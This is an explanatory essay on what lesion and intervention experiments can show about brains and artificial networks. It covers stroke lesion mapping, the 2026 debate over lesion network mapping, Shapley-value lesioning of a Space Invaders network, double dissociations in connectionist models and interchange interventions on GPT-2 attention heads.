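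Mah and colleagues used scans of 581 acute stroke patients to measure the resulting error. Nobody knows the true location of a real function with certainty, so they invented functions with known locations. For each of 90,469 voxels, they supposed that a function depended on that voxel alone and gave a simulated deficit to every patient whose lesion included it. Then they ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the true voxel to the centre of the region the analysis identified.

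The average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors broadly followed the arteries. For example, the analysis tended to shift functions from the cortex into the deep white matter. A larger sample would not remove the error, because the arteries have much the same layout in every patient.

More realistic simulations gave similar results. When Mah and colleagues assumed that a function usually failed once a fifth of a whole cortical area was damaged, the average error was 15.9 millimetres. They also simulated spatial neglect, in which a patient ignores one side of space, assuming that it usually followed damage to either of two areas, one frontal and one parietal. The analysis pointed mainly to the superior temporal gyrus, in the temporal lobe, where an earlier study of real patients had located neglect. The simulation shows how that study could have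 reached its result even if the critical areas were elsewhere, though it does not prove the study wrong.

Mah and colleagues argue that real deficits can only make the error larger. That is probably too strong, because errors in different directions could partly cancel, but their central result does not depend on this claim.

The single-voxel simulations do not model wiring. Every brain uses the same voxel for the function, no other region can replace it, and nothing reorganises, so the errors come entirely from the shapes of the lesions. In *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018) imagine a disease that destroys single voxels at random. The arteries could not then distort the map, but degeneracy would still be a problem, because a patient who lost a voxel in X could still perform the function using Y.

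Xu and colleagues argue that ignoring interactions between regions makes a lesion map coarser but leaves it broadly accurate, while ignoring how the arteries shape the pattern of damage can make it completely wrong. Their claim is about locating functions, but even with a map that showed exactly where unit A of the disinhibition circuit is, an investigator could wrongly conclude that A carries the signal. Xu and colleagues themselves cite a paradoxical lesion effect in humans, in which damage to the frontal eye field on one side reversed neglect caused by parietal damage on the other.

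Mah and colleagues suggest, among other things, studying small lesions with little collateral damage, but these are less likely to hit both X and Y, so they would make degeneracy even harder to detect. They prefer to analyse all the voxels together with machine learning. This found both areas in the neglect simulation, but they expect such models to need hundreds or thousands of patients. In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses*, Moore, Rorden and colleagues ran 384,780 analyses with simulated deficits and scans from 959 stroke survivors, and the results depended heavily on how they set up the analysis.

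In *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition*, Jha, Teotonio and colleagues (2020) studied 159 people with epilepsy, treating areas where the brain used unusually little glucose as lesions. These areas are less stereotyped than strokes, and they can include intact tissue that has stopped working normally because of a disconnection.

### Projecting lesions onto an average connectome

Patients with the same symptom often have lesions in different places. For example, Joutsa and colleagues note that hemichorea (involuntary movements on one side of the body) can follow damage outside the subthalamic nucleus, the deep structure usually associated with it. In 2015, Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others developed lesion network mapping to look for a network that such lesions have in common.

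It needs a map of the connections that each lesion disrupted, but patients are hardly ever scanned before their injury. Researchers therefore use a connectome, or map of connections, from healthy volunteers. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* shows how this works with 61 lesions:

1. Draw the outline of each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. In each of 1,000 healthy young adults, measure the resting functional connectivity between the area inside that outline and every other voxel.
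3. Combine the results into one map per lesion and keep only the strong connections.
4. Lay the 61 maps over one another and count how many lesions connect to each voxel.

"Connection" here means correlated activity, not necessarily a nerve fibre. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* explains that the method is appealing because it needs only routine clinical scans and estimates what the destroyed tissue was connected to, which nobody can measure once the tissue is dead.

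### The dispute of 2026

In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a critique of lesion network mapping in *Nature Neuroscience*. By then, researchers had used the method in more than 200 studies, and at least seven clinical trials relied on it, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. Van den Heuvel had noticed that a map for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression, then found similar maps for migraine, insomnia and vertigo. When his team placed hypothetical lesions at random, they got essentially the same map. The team's explanation is that the method repeatedly samples the same standard map of connections, according to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026).

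Suppose region H is strongly connected to P, Q, R and S, which are not connected to one another. One symptom follows damage to P or Q, and another follows damage to R or S. Every lesion is in a region connected to H, so H gets the highest score for both symptoms. It would also get the highest score if the lesions were spread over the four regions at random. H's score is therefore not evidence that it is involved in either symptom, although it may be involved in one of them.

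In general, if researchers average the lesion maps without a threshold, the score of region j is

m(j) = Σ p(i) × C(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of lesions in region i, and C(i, j) is the strength of the connection between i and j in the healthy volunteers. A condition affects the result only through p. The more evenly its lesions are spread over the brain, the closer m(j) comes to the average strength of j's connections, which is the same for every condition.

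Defenders of the method accept that raw maps can be unspecific but say their statistical tests deal with this. Boes told The Transmitter that well-matched comparison groups can remove the shared pattern, and that researchers should test whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients. *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data and found condition-specific results. Siddiqi says van den Heuvel's team left out the specificity tests, which compare the lesions behind one symptom with those behind others. Fox conceded that he and his colleagues had never published a clear guide to the analysis.

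In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, a May 2026 preprint, Cui, Zhu and colleagues addressed the problem of random lesions. They moved each lesion to a random place in the brain 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and, roughly, how much the lesions overlapped. They kept a region only if the real lesions connected to it more consistently than the random ones did. A hub such as H therefore needs a higher score than other regions do to be kept.

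| Lesions | Regions that passed the test |
|---|---|
| Visual deficits (40) | Visual cortex and the thalamic relay for vision |
| Amnesia (43) | Cingulate cortex and hippocampus |
| Stuttering (20) | Putamen |
| Migraine (11) | None |
| Mixed conditions (100) | None |
| Synthetic lesions (100) | None |

Cui and colleagues also compared two forms of anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own deficit. The maps for patients unaware of a movement problem and those for patients unaware of a visual one shared an area near the midline. After the researchers subtracted the shared pattern, the remaining maps mainly covered the motor and visual systems, respectively.

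The empty maps for mixed and synthetic lesions are good evidence that the test controls false positives. The positive results are harder to judge. Lesions that cause visual deficits are often in the visual system, so a simple overlap of the lesions might have identified much the same area. The migraine data were 11 locations of reduced grey matter from a meta-analysis, so the empty map for migraine could reflect the small sample. The preprint covers ten conditions, but its main text gives separate maps for only six. Addiction, one of the conditions that had made van den Heuvel suspicious, is not among the six. The total number of lesions is also unclear, because the abstract gives 333 but the group sizes in the methods add up to 384.

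Van den Heuvel does not accept that further tests can fix a method that draws every network from a single connectome. František Váša, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the critique, told Askham that the truth lies "somewhere in between", because the critique did not rule out condition-specific information in the maps. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, suggested that the shared pattern may be worth studying. Her team had found that lesion maps based on symptoms also converge for unrelated conditions.

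An overlap map without a comparison to random or unrelated lesions is therefore weak evidence for a symptom-specific network. It is still unclear whether better tests can recover such networks for most conditions. Some researchers have already changed their practice. For example, *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* tests its results against randomly placed damage on the same connectome.

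Predicting deficits in new patients would be a more direct test, but that evidence is disputed too. Askham mentions a 2020 study in which lesion network mapping failed to predict deficits after stroke. Cohen, Ferguson and Fox (2021) argued the opposite in their reply, *Lesion network mapping predicts post-stroke behavioural deficits and improves localization*.

### One wiring for every patient

Comparing real lesions with random ones tests whether a pattern is specific to a condition, but not whether the connectome fits the patient. The depression study used the same connectome for the real and random data, as such a test must. The method could therefore pass this test and still give the wrong answer about what a particular patient lost.

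Using one connectome assumes that the patient's brain was wired like the average volunteer's before the injury, which age alone makes doubtful. The volunteers in the aggression and neglect studies were young adults, but the mean age of the stroke patients was 62 in Mah and colleagues' sample and 72.5 in Moore and colleagues'. People of the same age differ too. Seghier and Price report that language depends mainly on the right hemisphere in about 7 per cent of people, and that known factors of this kind explain less than 30 per cent of the variation in brain function between people.

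An average connectome may not match any individual brain. Suppose region A has a connection of strength 0.8 to X and none to Y in half the population, and the reverse in the other half. In the average connectome, A has a connection of strength 0.4 to both. Damage to A would cut off X in some patients and Y in others, but using the method, we would infer a moderate disruption of both in everyone.

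Lesion network mapping will always give two patients with the same lesion the same map, even if one can no longer speak and the other speaks normally. The method can suggest why different lesions cause the same symptom, but it cannot by itself explain why patients with the same lesion have different symptoms. In *Tritonia*, explaining such differences depended on measuring a synapse in each animal.

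The assumption also appears outside lesion network mapping. Nave and colleagues tested each patient's abilities before and after surgery, but they estimated the damage to white-matter tracts by laying the surgical cavity over a population atlas. Unlike a stroke, planned surgery gives researchers a chance to scan the patient's own connections beforehand, although the tumour may already have changed them.

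## Exhaustive lesioning of small artificial networks

Researchers can lesion a small artificial network thousands of times, in many combinations, and the network does not recover or reorganise unless they retrain it. Because they know all the wiring, they can also work out how the network does its task, then check whether a lesion method gives the right answer.

Engineered devices allow the same kind of check. Chater and Ganis (1991) systematically lesioned a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules, or separate working parts. Later, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and recorded which video games would no longer boot. Some transistors appeared to matter for only one game. Jonas and Kording called this result "grossly misleading" because a transistor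 performs a simple operation that is not specific to any game.

An earlier study had removed only one transistor at a time. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single lesions with combined ones.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

In the arcade game Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from the bottom of the screen and dodges their fire. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved networks to play the game using an algorithm called NEAT, which changes the nodes and connections as well as the connection strengths, so they did not have to design the wiring themselves. They ran the algorithm 32 times and kept the highest-scoring network.

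The playing network has 19 nodes and 51 connections. A separate network, which was left intact, compresses each screen image into six numbers. The playing network receives two images at a time, because a single image does not show which way a shot is moving, so it has 12 input nodes. It also has six output nodes, one for each possible action, and one hidden node. The input nodes are labelled with negative numbers, such as −4.

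The network is a weak player, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. But it had learned something, since its average fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise and to 129 when they shuffled its connection strengths. Scores vary widely (this network had reached 1,300 during evolution), so they tested each single lesion over 8,192 games.

They lesioned a connection by stopping it from passing on any signal, and a node by disabling its connections. The strengths of the remaining connections stayed fixed.

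### Where single lesions misled

Inputs −1 and −9 looked like the most important nodes, because removing either one seriously lowered the score. Removing most of the others made little difference, and node 0 seemed unimportant. Removing node 4 or input −5 raised the score.

The results for connections did not fit this pattern. Cutting the connection from node 0 to itself did the most damage, yet lesioning node 0, which removes that connection and the node's ten others, did no harm.

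This happens because input −4 excites node 0, the output for "no action", while the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, input −4 can push node 0 above the other outputs, and the agent then stops moving and shooting.

| Removed | Node 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Held down by the loop | Normal |
| Connection from −4 to node 0 | Not driven | Normal |
| Loop | Overactive | Agent freezes |
| Both connections | Not driven | Normal |
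| Node 0 and all its connections | Silent | Normal |

The loop corresponds to A in the disinhibition circuit, and the connection from −4 to B. Here the paradoxical lesion effect appeared in a network that nobody had designed to show it. The activity of the inputs also contributes, because input −1, which drives node 4, tends to be low when −4 is high. Node 4, one of the agent's most frequent actions, is therefore weakest when node 0 is most strongly driven.

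Evolution could have solved the problem by deleting the connection from −4, and Fakhar and Hilgetag call the loop costly and suboptimal. A network with neither connection could play just as well and would have no loop to lesion. The loop is important because of how this network happened to evolve, so its importance is not evidence that playing Space Invaders requires such a loop.

### What the Shapley values added

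Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many combinations of lesions. Node 0 now ranked first among the nodes, and the loop first among the connections. Removing only the connection from −4 to node 0 had made almost no difference, but its Shapley value was large and negative because the connection does harm when the loop is missing.

Fakhar and Hilgetag concluded that single lesions give biased results. But the single lesions correctly showed that the intact network can do without node 0. It would be wrong to infer from this that nothing about node 0 matters. The loop does not fully explain node 0's own rank. Removing the node is harmless when all the other nodes are intact, so its high value must come from combinations in which others are missing too. Fakhar and Hilgetag do not identify those combinations.

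They also interpret the values as shares of the score. The values should add up to 337, so a node with a value of 80 would account for nearly a quarter of the network's performance. But Shapley values add up to the difference between the intact score and the score with every unit removed. The percentages are therefore correct only if a fully lesioned network scores zero, and even random play earns 148 points.

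Fakhar and Hilgetag studied pairs of connections using the interaction measure that Kaufman and colleagues had applied to the worm. The loop and the connection from −4 had by far the strongest positive interaction. Several other pairs also showed paradoxical effects, but how many depends on the cut-off for ignoring weak interactions, which Fakhar and Hilgetag admit was arbitrary.

They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the nodes' activity, as Alstott and colleagues had done for the human cortex. Lesions that changed the correlations more also lowered the score more, but the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values. Both measurements come from the same single lesions, so neither can measure what happens when two connections are missing. An investigator could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation of the single-lesion ranking.

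### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Fakhar and Hilgetag describe their lesioning as exhaustive because they lesioned every unit singly, but they did not test every combination. Nineteen nodes allow 524,288 combinations, and 51 connections allow more than two quadrillion. For combined lesions, they therefore put the units in random orders, lesioned them one after another in each order, and averaged the resulting changes in score for each unit.

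The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Its standard error is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of a unit's changes across orders and m is the number of orders. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many orders.

Sampling works least well for units that matter in only a few combinations. Suppose a network has 20 parallel copies of a unit and needs only one. Losing a copy matters only when the other 19 have already been removed, which happens in one order out of 20, so each copy has a value of 0.05. With 1,000 sampled orders, the standard error is about 0.007. With 100, it is about 0.022, nearly half the value.

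Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders for single units and 100 for pairs, so their interaction estimates are less certain than their Shapley values. They found that more orders gave consistent values for this network, but warn that other networks may need more. The 1,000 orders produced about 70,000 combinations, each tested over 16 games, or roughly 1.1 million games. At 16 games each, testing every combination of nodes would have taken about 8.4 million games, so an exact answer was probably feasible for the nodes, though it was not for the connections.

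Aharonov-Barki and colleagues argued for lesioning several units at once in 2003, and Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues introduced the Shapley version of the method in 2004. Two years later they described a form of it for larger neurocontrollers, which are networks that control an agent's behaviour. The method's main limitation is still the number of tests it requires, because each new combination of lesions means testing the whole network again.

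Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions alongside other methods to test specific hypotheses, and relying on them less to map functions. They cite an experiment in which mice had to remember a choice briefly. Neurons in a frontal motor area stayed active during the delay. Disturbing these neurons sometimes switched them from one stable pattern of activity to another, and the mouse then chose wrongly. Together with a computer model, this result suggested how the area contributes to the decision. The researchers had not set out to show that short-term memory is located there.

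Nobody can test every combination of lesions in an animal, so Fakhar and Hilgetag also suggest building artificial networks from maps of real brain connections, lesioning them thoroughly and testing the resulting predictions in living brains. In their own study, Shapley values led them to node 0, but they found the mechanism by examining the node's connections and recording the activity around it.

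### Do double dissociations reveal what units do?

The Space Invaders network had only one score, so it could not show a double dissociation. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) used tasks with several kinds of item. Farah had shown that highly interactive models can produce double dissociations, but Medler and colleagues pointed out that her models had specialised parts from the start. They wanted to know whether units become specialised through training, and whether double dissociations then show what the units specialise in.

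In their first task, a network must copy eight bits. If the first four bits are all the same, it must instead flip the last three and copy the rest. For example, 01010011 stays as it is, but 11110011 becomes 11110100. Of the 256 possible patterns, 224 follow the copying rule and 32 follow this "sub-rule". The task imitates English spelling, in which most words have regular pronunciations but some groups of words do not.

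Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units each, then removed one hidden unit at a time by holding its activity at zero. These are the averages per network:

| Effect of removing one unit | Number of units |
|---|---|
| No deficit | 2.55 |
| Similar error rates on both kinds of pattern | 4.75 |
| More errors on sub-rule patterns | 4.75 |
| More errors on rule patterns | 3.90 |

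The networks therefore showed double dissociations. In one network that Medler and colleagues describe in detail, the deficits matched the units' activity well. Ten units each responded to a single input bit, and losing nearly any one of them impaired performance on rule patterns more than on sub-rule patterns. Three units responded to sub-rule patterns, and losing any one of them impaired performance on sub-rule patterns more.

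The match was looser in the second task, which was to classify logical arguments based on "or", "not both" or "if … then". Medler and colleagues trained two types of network with nine hidden units. In the sigmoid type, a hidden unit becomes more active as its total input rises. In the Gaussian type, it responds only when its total input is close to a particular value. The table shows the units behind each double dissociation, with the number of errors after their removal:

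| Network and unit | "Or" | "Not both" | "If … then" | What the unit responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, H5 | 0 | 0 | 192 | "If … then" and "not both" |
| Gaussian, H6 | 0 | 192 | 0 | "Not both" |
| Sigmoid, H2 | 167 | 0 | 150 | "If … then" and "or" |
| Sigmoid, H8 | 0 | 144 | 163 | "If … then" and "not both" |

H5 in the Gaussian network responds to both "if … then" and "not both", but removing it causes errors only on "if … then", so the network can evidently handle "not both" without it. An investigator who looked only at the errors would correctly conclude from the double dissociation that H5 and H6 do different things, but would miss that H5 also responds to "not both".

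The two networks had learned the same problem but responded differently to damage. Removing either of two units from the Gaussian network caused at most two errors, while every lesion of the sigmoid network caused at least 22. Medler and colleagues also measured how selective each unit was, using the variance of its activity. Selectivity accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in total errors between lesions in the Gaussian network, but for a statistically non-significant 13 per cent in the sigmoid network. However, they report only one network of each type for this task, so the differences may be specific to these two networks.

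Medler and colleagues conclude that a network needs some specialised units to produce a double dissociation, but that investigators should be very careful about inferring a unit's function from deficits alone.

### Opposite deficits from one reading network

Units can specialise without forming separate modules. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut lesioned a network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) that was built to pronounce written words via their meanings. Letters activate hidden units, which activate features of meaning. "Clean-up" units then exchange signals with these features until the pattern settles on the meaning of a known word. Concrete words have more features than abstract ones, but the same parts of the network process both.

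Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients whose reading Plaut wanted to explain. CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, and PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. In Plaut's network, cutting connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, this happens because concrete words have more features, so they make better use of the clean-up connections and depend less on the direct route. Standard reasoning from these opposite impairments would lead to the wrong conclusion that each type of word has its own module.

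Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is only about terminology, since the two sets of connections clearly do different things whether or not we call them modules. He suggests avoiding the word. This settles much of the dispute, but not all of it, because Plaut also found that random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have the same amount of damage in the same place.

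Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested this in a simpler network with no hidden units, in which letters connect directly to 113 features of meaning and the features connect to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each to get 100 simulated patients, and then removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random.

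Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, but some simulated patients showed the opposite at every level of damage. Damage to the connections between features almost always impaired concrete words more. Results from copies of the same trained network were scattered among those from other networks, so the outcome seemed to depend more on which connections were lost than on which network was damaged.

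This supports Plaut's warning about single patients, but the test was lenient. Malharin and colleagues counted a patient as having a disproportionate deficit if performance was worse on one type of word than the other, however small the difference. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-route network are only the tails of a bell curve. For example, if random lesions affect two tasks equally on average and the difference between the scores is normally distributed, about five patients in 100 will have scores that differ by more than two standard deviations, split between the two directions. Researchers who reported only the most striking cases would find a double dissociation.

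### What a double dissociation still supports

Davies describes a stricter definition that removes some of these problems. It requires that patient A does better than patient B on one task, and B does better than A on the other. If both differences are reliable, the patients cannot simply have lost different amounts of a single resource that helps with both tasks. Their lesions must differ in kind, and the tasks must depend on the system in different ways.

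A double dissociation does not mean that each task has its own part of the system. Davies describes a system with two modules that both support both tasks. If one task relies more on the first module and the other task more on the second, partial damage to each can produce a double dissociation. Plaut's reading network works similarly. A double dissociation can even occur without modules. Damage to two different places in the visual cortex can leave one patient blind at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and another at 15 degrees, although the cells for these positions belong to one continuous map.

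A double dissociation can still rule out a specific theory. In the 1960s, the leading model of memory held that information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM fitted this model, because he could repeat a string of digits but could not store new events. But another patient, KF, learned new material normally even though he could repeat only the first of two digits. Together, the two cases shifted support towards models with another route into long-term memory.

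KF's single dissociation was the main evidence here because the model had predicted it could not happen. Chater likewise notes that a single dissociation, in patients who can read whole words but not invented ones, challenges some network models of reading. He rejects double dissociation as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure and would judge each deficit on its merits. This is consistent with the results from the artificial networks, where a pattern of deficits was most informative when researchers had a definite mechanism to test it against.

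### Early ablations of trained classifiers

By the late 2010s, researchers were applying the same approach to networks that recognise images. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 94.6 per cent. Removing one unit from the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. A third lesion lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved the recognition of fives by 5.7 points.

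Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs. When they removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misread more than half of the sixes, although it had read those same sixes correctly after losing either unit alone. They interpreted this as redundancy that removing single units had not revealed.

They then removed groups of filters, the units that detect visual patterns, from VGG-19, a much larger image classifier. Accuracy fell sharply after damage to some layers, but one more round of training restored most of it. In one of the two most important layers, they removed about 80 per cent of the filters in stages, retraining the network after each stage, and its final accuracy was within four points of the original. This recovery required new learning, so it does not show that the trained network already had a backup.

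### Small size, one task, one network

The networks that researchers can lesion most thoroughly are also the most likely to mislead them about larger ones. Bullinaria explains that in a small network a single hidden unit can dominate an output, and so act as a module in its own right. He measures this with the ratio

C = c / T

where c is the unit's contribution to an output's total input and T is that total. If C is much less than 1, losing the unit changes little. In the linear network with readout weights of (3, −1), for example, the first unit contributes 3x to a total of 2x, so C is 1.5 and its removal reverses the output.

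Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned a mixture of regular and irregular items. In the smaller network, many contributions were larger than their totals, but very few were in the larger one. In earlier work, he and Chater had found that apparent double dissociations disappeared as networks grew, leaving a single dissociation in which irregular items failed first. Regular items survive more damage because training on each one also strengthens the others. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding such artefacts can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

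Medler and colleagues took their copying task from Bullinaria and Chater but used only 16 hidden units, so their double dissociation between rules and sub-rules might not appear in a larger network. But Bullinaria found that a large network without modules can still produce a strong double dissociation if irregular items appear much more often than regular ones during training.

Using a single task is also a problem, because a node that is useless in Space Invaders might be essential in another game. Even within one game, a total score can hide opposite effects, just as overall accuracy hid the digit network's improvement at recognising fives after it lost a unit. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest dividing behaviour into components and calculating each unit's contribution to each component.

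Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned only one of their 32 evolved networks, so nobody knows how many of the others relied on an inhibitory loop. Meyes and colleagues, however, trained 20 more digit networks with different random starting weights. They removed each first-layer unit in turn from every network and measured the loss for each digit. Ones and fours tended to depend on a few units more than twos did, but the pattern varied between networks.

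## Trained networks that match in accuracy and differ inside

Training adjusts a network's weights, the strengths of its connections, until its answers are right, but it does not determine how the network reaches them. One source of variation is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, including the starting weights. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared networks that had learned the same task almost perfectly, from recurrent networks with six hidden units to language models. They found that equally accurate networks carried the answer in different numbers of units, and worked out what a finite series of experiments can establish about such differences.

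### Swapping activity instead of removing it

Their main tool is the interchange intervention, which replaces a unit's activity on one input with its activity on another:

1. Run the network on a donor input and record the activity of a set of units, S.
2. Run it on a base input, but give the units in S their donor activity.
3. Count a success if the network now gives the answer that the donor's information calls for.

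If S succeeds on nearly all pairs of inputs, it carries the information that determines the answer. He and colleagues define circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.9.

An interchange gives a unit activity that it would normally have on some other input, whereas a lesion takes its activity away. The results can be very different, as the five three-unit circuits show. This table gives the success rate for swapping one unit, averaged over the two possible pairs (base 0 with donor 1, and base 1 with donor 0):

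| Circuit | A | B | C | Circuit size at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Duplicate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disinhibition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the disinhibition circuit, A is on for both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing, although removing it abolishes the behaviour.

Circuit size is also a poor guide to how well a network withstands damage. The parallel circuit has the largest circuit size in the table and survives any single lesion, while the chain has a circuit size of 1 and survives none.

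Interchanges do separate the duplicate and backup circuits, which no combination of lesions can, because an interchange starts with a recording of B's activity.

### Two heads or three

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, whose hidden units carry their activity from one step to the next. Each network reads six bits one at a time and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (the parity). All 30 gave correct answers on all 64 possible sequences.

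The swap takes place after three bits. Suppose the base starts with 110, which has an even number of ones, and the donor starts with 100, which has an odd number. If the last three bits are 010, the full base sequence has three ones, so the normal answer is "odd". If the swapped units carry the parity, the network will continue as though it had read 100 and answer "even". He and colleagues calculated the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of base, donor and remaining bits. In half of these combinations the base and the donor have the same parity, so swapping no units at all succeeds about half the time.

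At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks had a circuit size of 2, nineteen had a size of 3, and one had a size of 4, although nobody could have distinguished these groups by the networks' answers.

In the indirect-object identification task, the language models had to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary, because John has already appeared twice. At the last word, He and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with those from a donor sentence, which repeats Mary instead of John, so its answer is John. They counted a success if the model then preferred the donor's answer.

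They tested GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and five Stanford models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their seed. Each has 144 attention heads. The middle columns show the success rate of the best single head, pair and trio:

| Model | Accuracy | One head | Two | Three | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
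| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

He and colleagues tried every pair of heads in every model, so the sizes at 0.9 are exact for their 2,048 pairs of sentences. The 4 for GPT-2 small is less certain, because for larger sets they searched only the 14 most influential heads.

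GPT-2 small's best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time, while every Stanford model has a pair that succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. The Stanford models also have their own training recipe and scale attention differently from layer to layer, so the seed cannot be the whole explanation.

The differences are smaller among the five Stanford models, which differ only in seed. The best pair of heads in each model succeeds at a rate between 0.905 and 0.975. At a threshold of 0.9, all five models need two heads, and at 0.95, two of them need a third. Because circuit size is a whole number of heads while success rates vary continuously, a small change in the threshold can create or remove a difference in circuit size between two models.

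A single model can also cross the 0.95 threshold during training. He and colleagues examined seed 21 at five stages in the second half of training. The success rate of the best pair of heads was 0.958, then 0.937, 0.944, 0.940 and 0.963, so the circuit size at 0.95 went from 2 heads to 3 and back to 2. Accuracy stayed between 98.5 and 99.2 per cent. A difference of one head between two seeds may therefore be no larger than the change in one model over a short period of training. Similarly, a difference between two sea slugs may only reflect how each animal varies from day to day.

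### What an experiment can certify

He and colleagues' theory starts from a claim about a network, such as "at most two heads suffice". Some conceivable networks would make the claim false. Experiments can certify it only if their results would distinguish the real network from every one of those. The theory measures how well they can do so with a single number:

D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ w(a) × K(a, θ, θ′)

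Here θ is the real network, and θ′ is any network for which the claim is false. Each a is an experiment the investigator can run, and w(a) is the share of trials that use it. K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the experiment would turn out in the two networks, and it is 0 if the results would look the same. For a given mix of experiments, the minimum is reached at the θ′ that is hardest to tell from θ. The maximum is reached at the mix that best separates θ from its hardest θ′.

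If D* is 0, more trials do not help. If it is above 0, a procedure that is sure to eventually certify the claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average, where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim.

He and colleagues built a pair of networks to show how D* can be 0. The first is recurrent, with four units that each compute the parity of the other three. The second is a feed-forward chain of four units, each copying the one before. All the units make random errors. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output appears two steps later, in unit 1 of the recurrent network and unit 3 of the chain. At the error rates He and colleagues chose, the output matches the input about 58 per cent of the time in both networks. An investigator who only sets the input and reads the output two steps later cannot tell the networks apart.

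Recording a single interior unit is enough to favour the right network by odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

A lesion would also distinguish the two networks. Unit 4 of the chain comes after the output, so removing it doesn't affect the output. In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output through units 2, 3 and 4 together. If unit 4 is stuck at 0, changing the input still flips both units 2 and 3, which leaves their parity unchanged, so the output no longer depends on the input.

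The two networks differ in integrated information (0.28 bits versus 0), which one contested theory equates with consciousness, but the point about experiments does not depend on that theory. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input-output behaviour at any chosen delay.

Recordings can also fail to distinguish networks that differ inside. In a five-unit parity network with two unrecorded units, recordings of the other three depend only on the product of the two hidden units' reliabilities, however long the recording lasts. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen value once is enough to distinguish networks that share the same product. Revealing the difference in the sign-swapped backup circuit also took an intervention, because that difference never appeared in undisturbed activity.

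For claims about circuit size, D* depends on the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, and the number of interventions grows as the inverse square of that gap. With α at 0.05 and a threshold of 0.9, certifying that two heads suffice took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair succeeds at a rate of 0.975. For seed 343, whose best pair succeeds at a rate of 0.905, it took 72,728.

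Researchers usually estimate each circuit's success rate from one batch of prompts. He and colleagues tested this shortcut on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The false claims passed 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. A published difference of one head between two models may therefore be a sampling error.

### Audits of larger models

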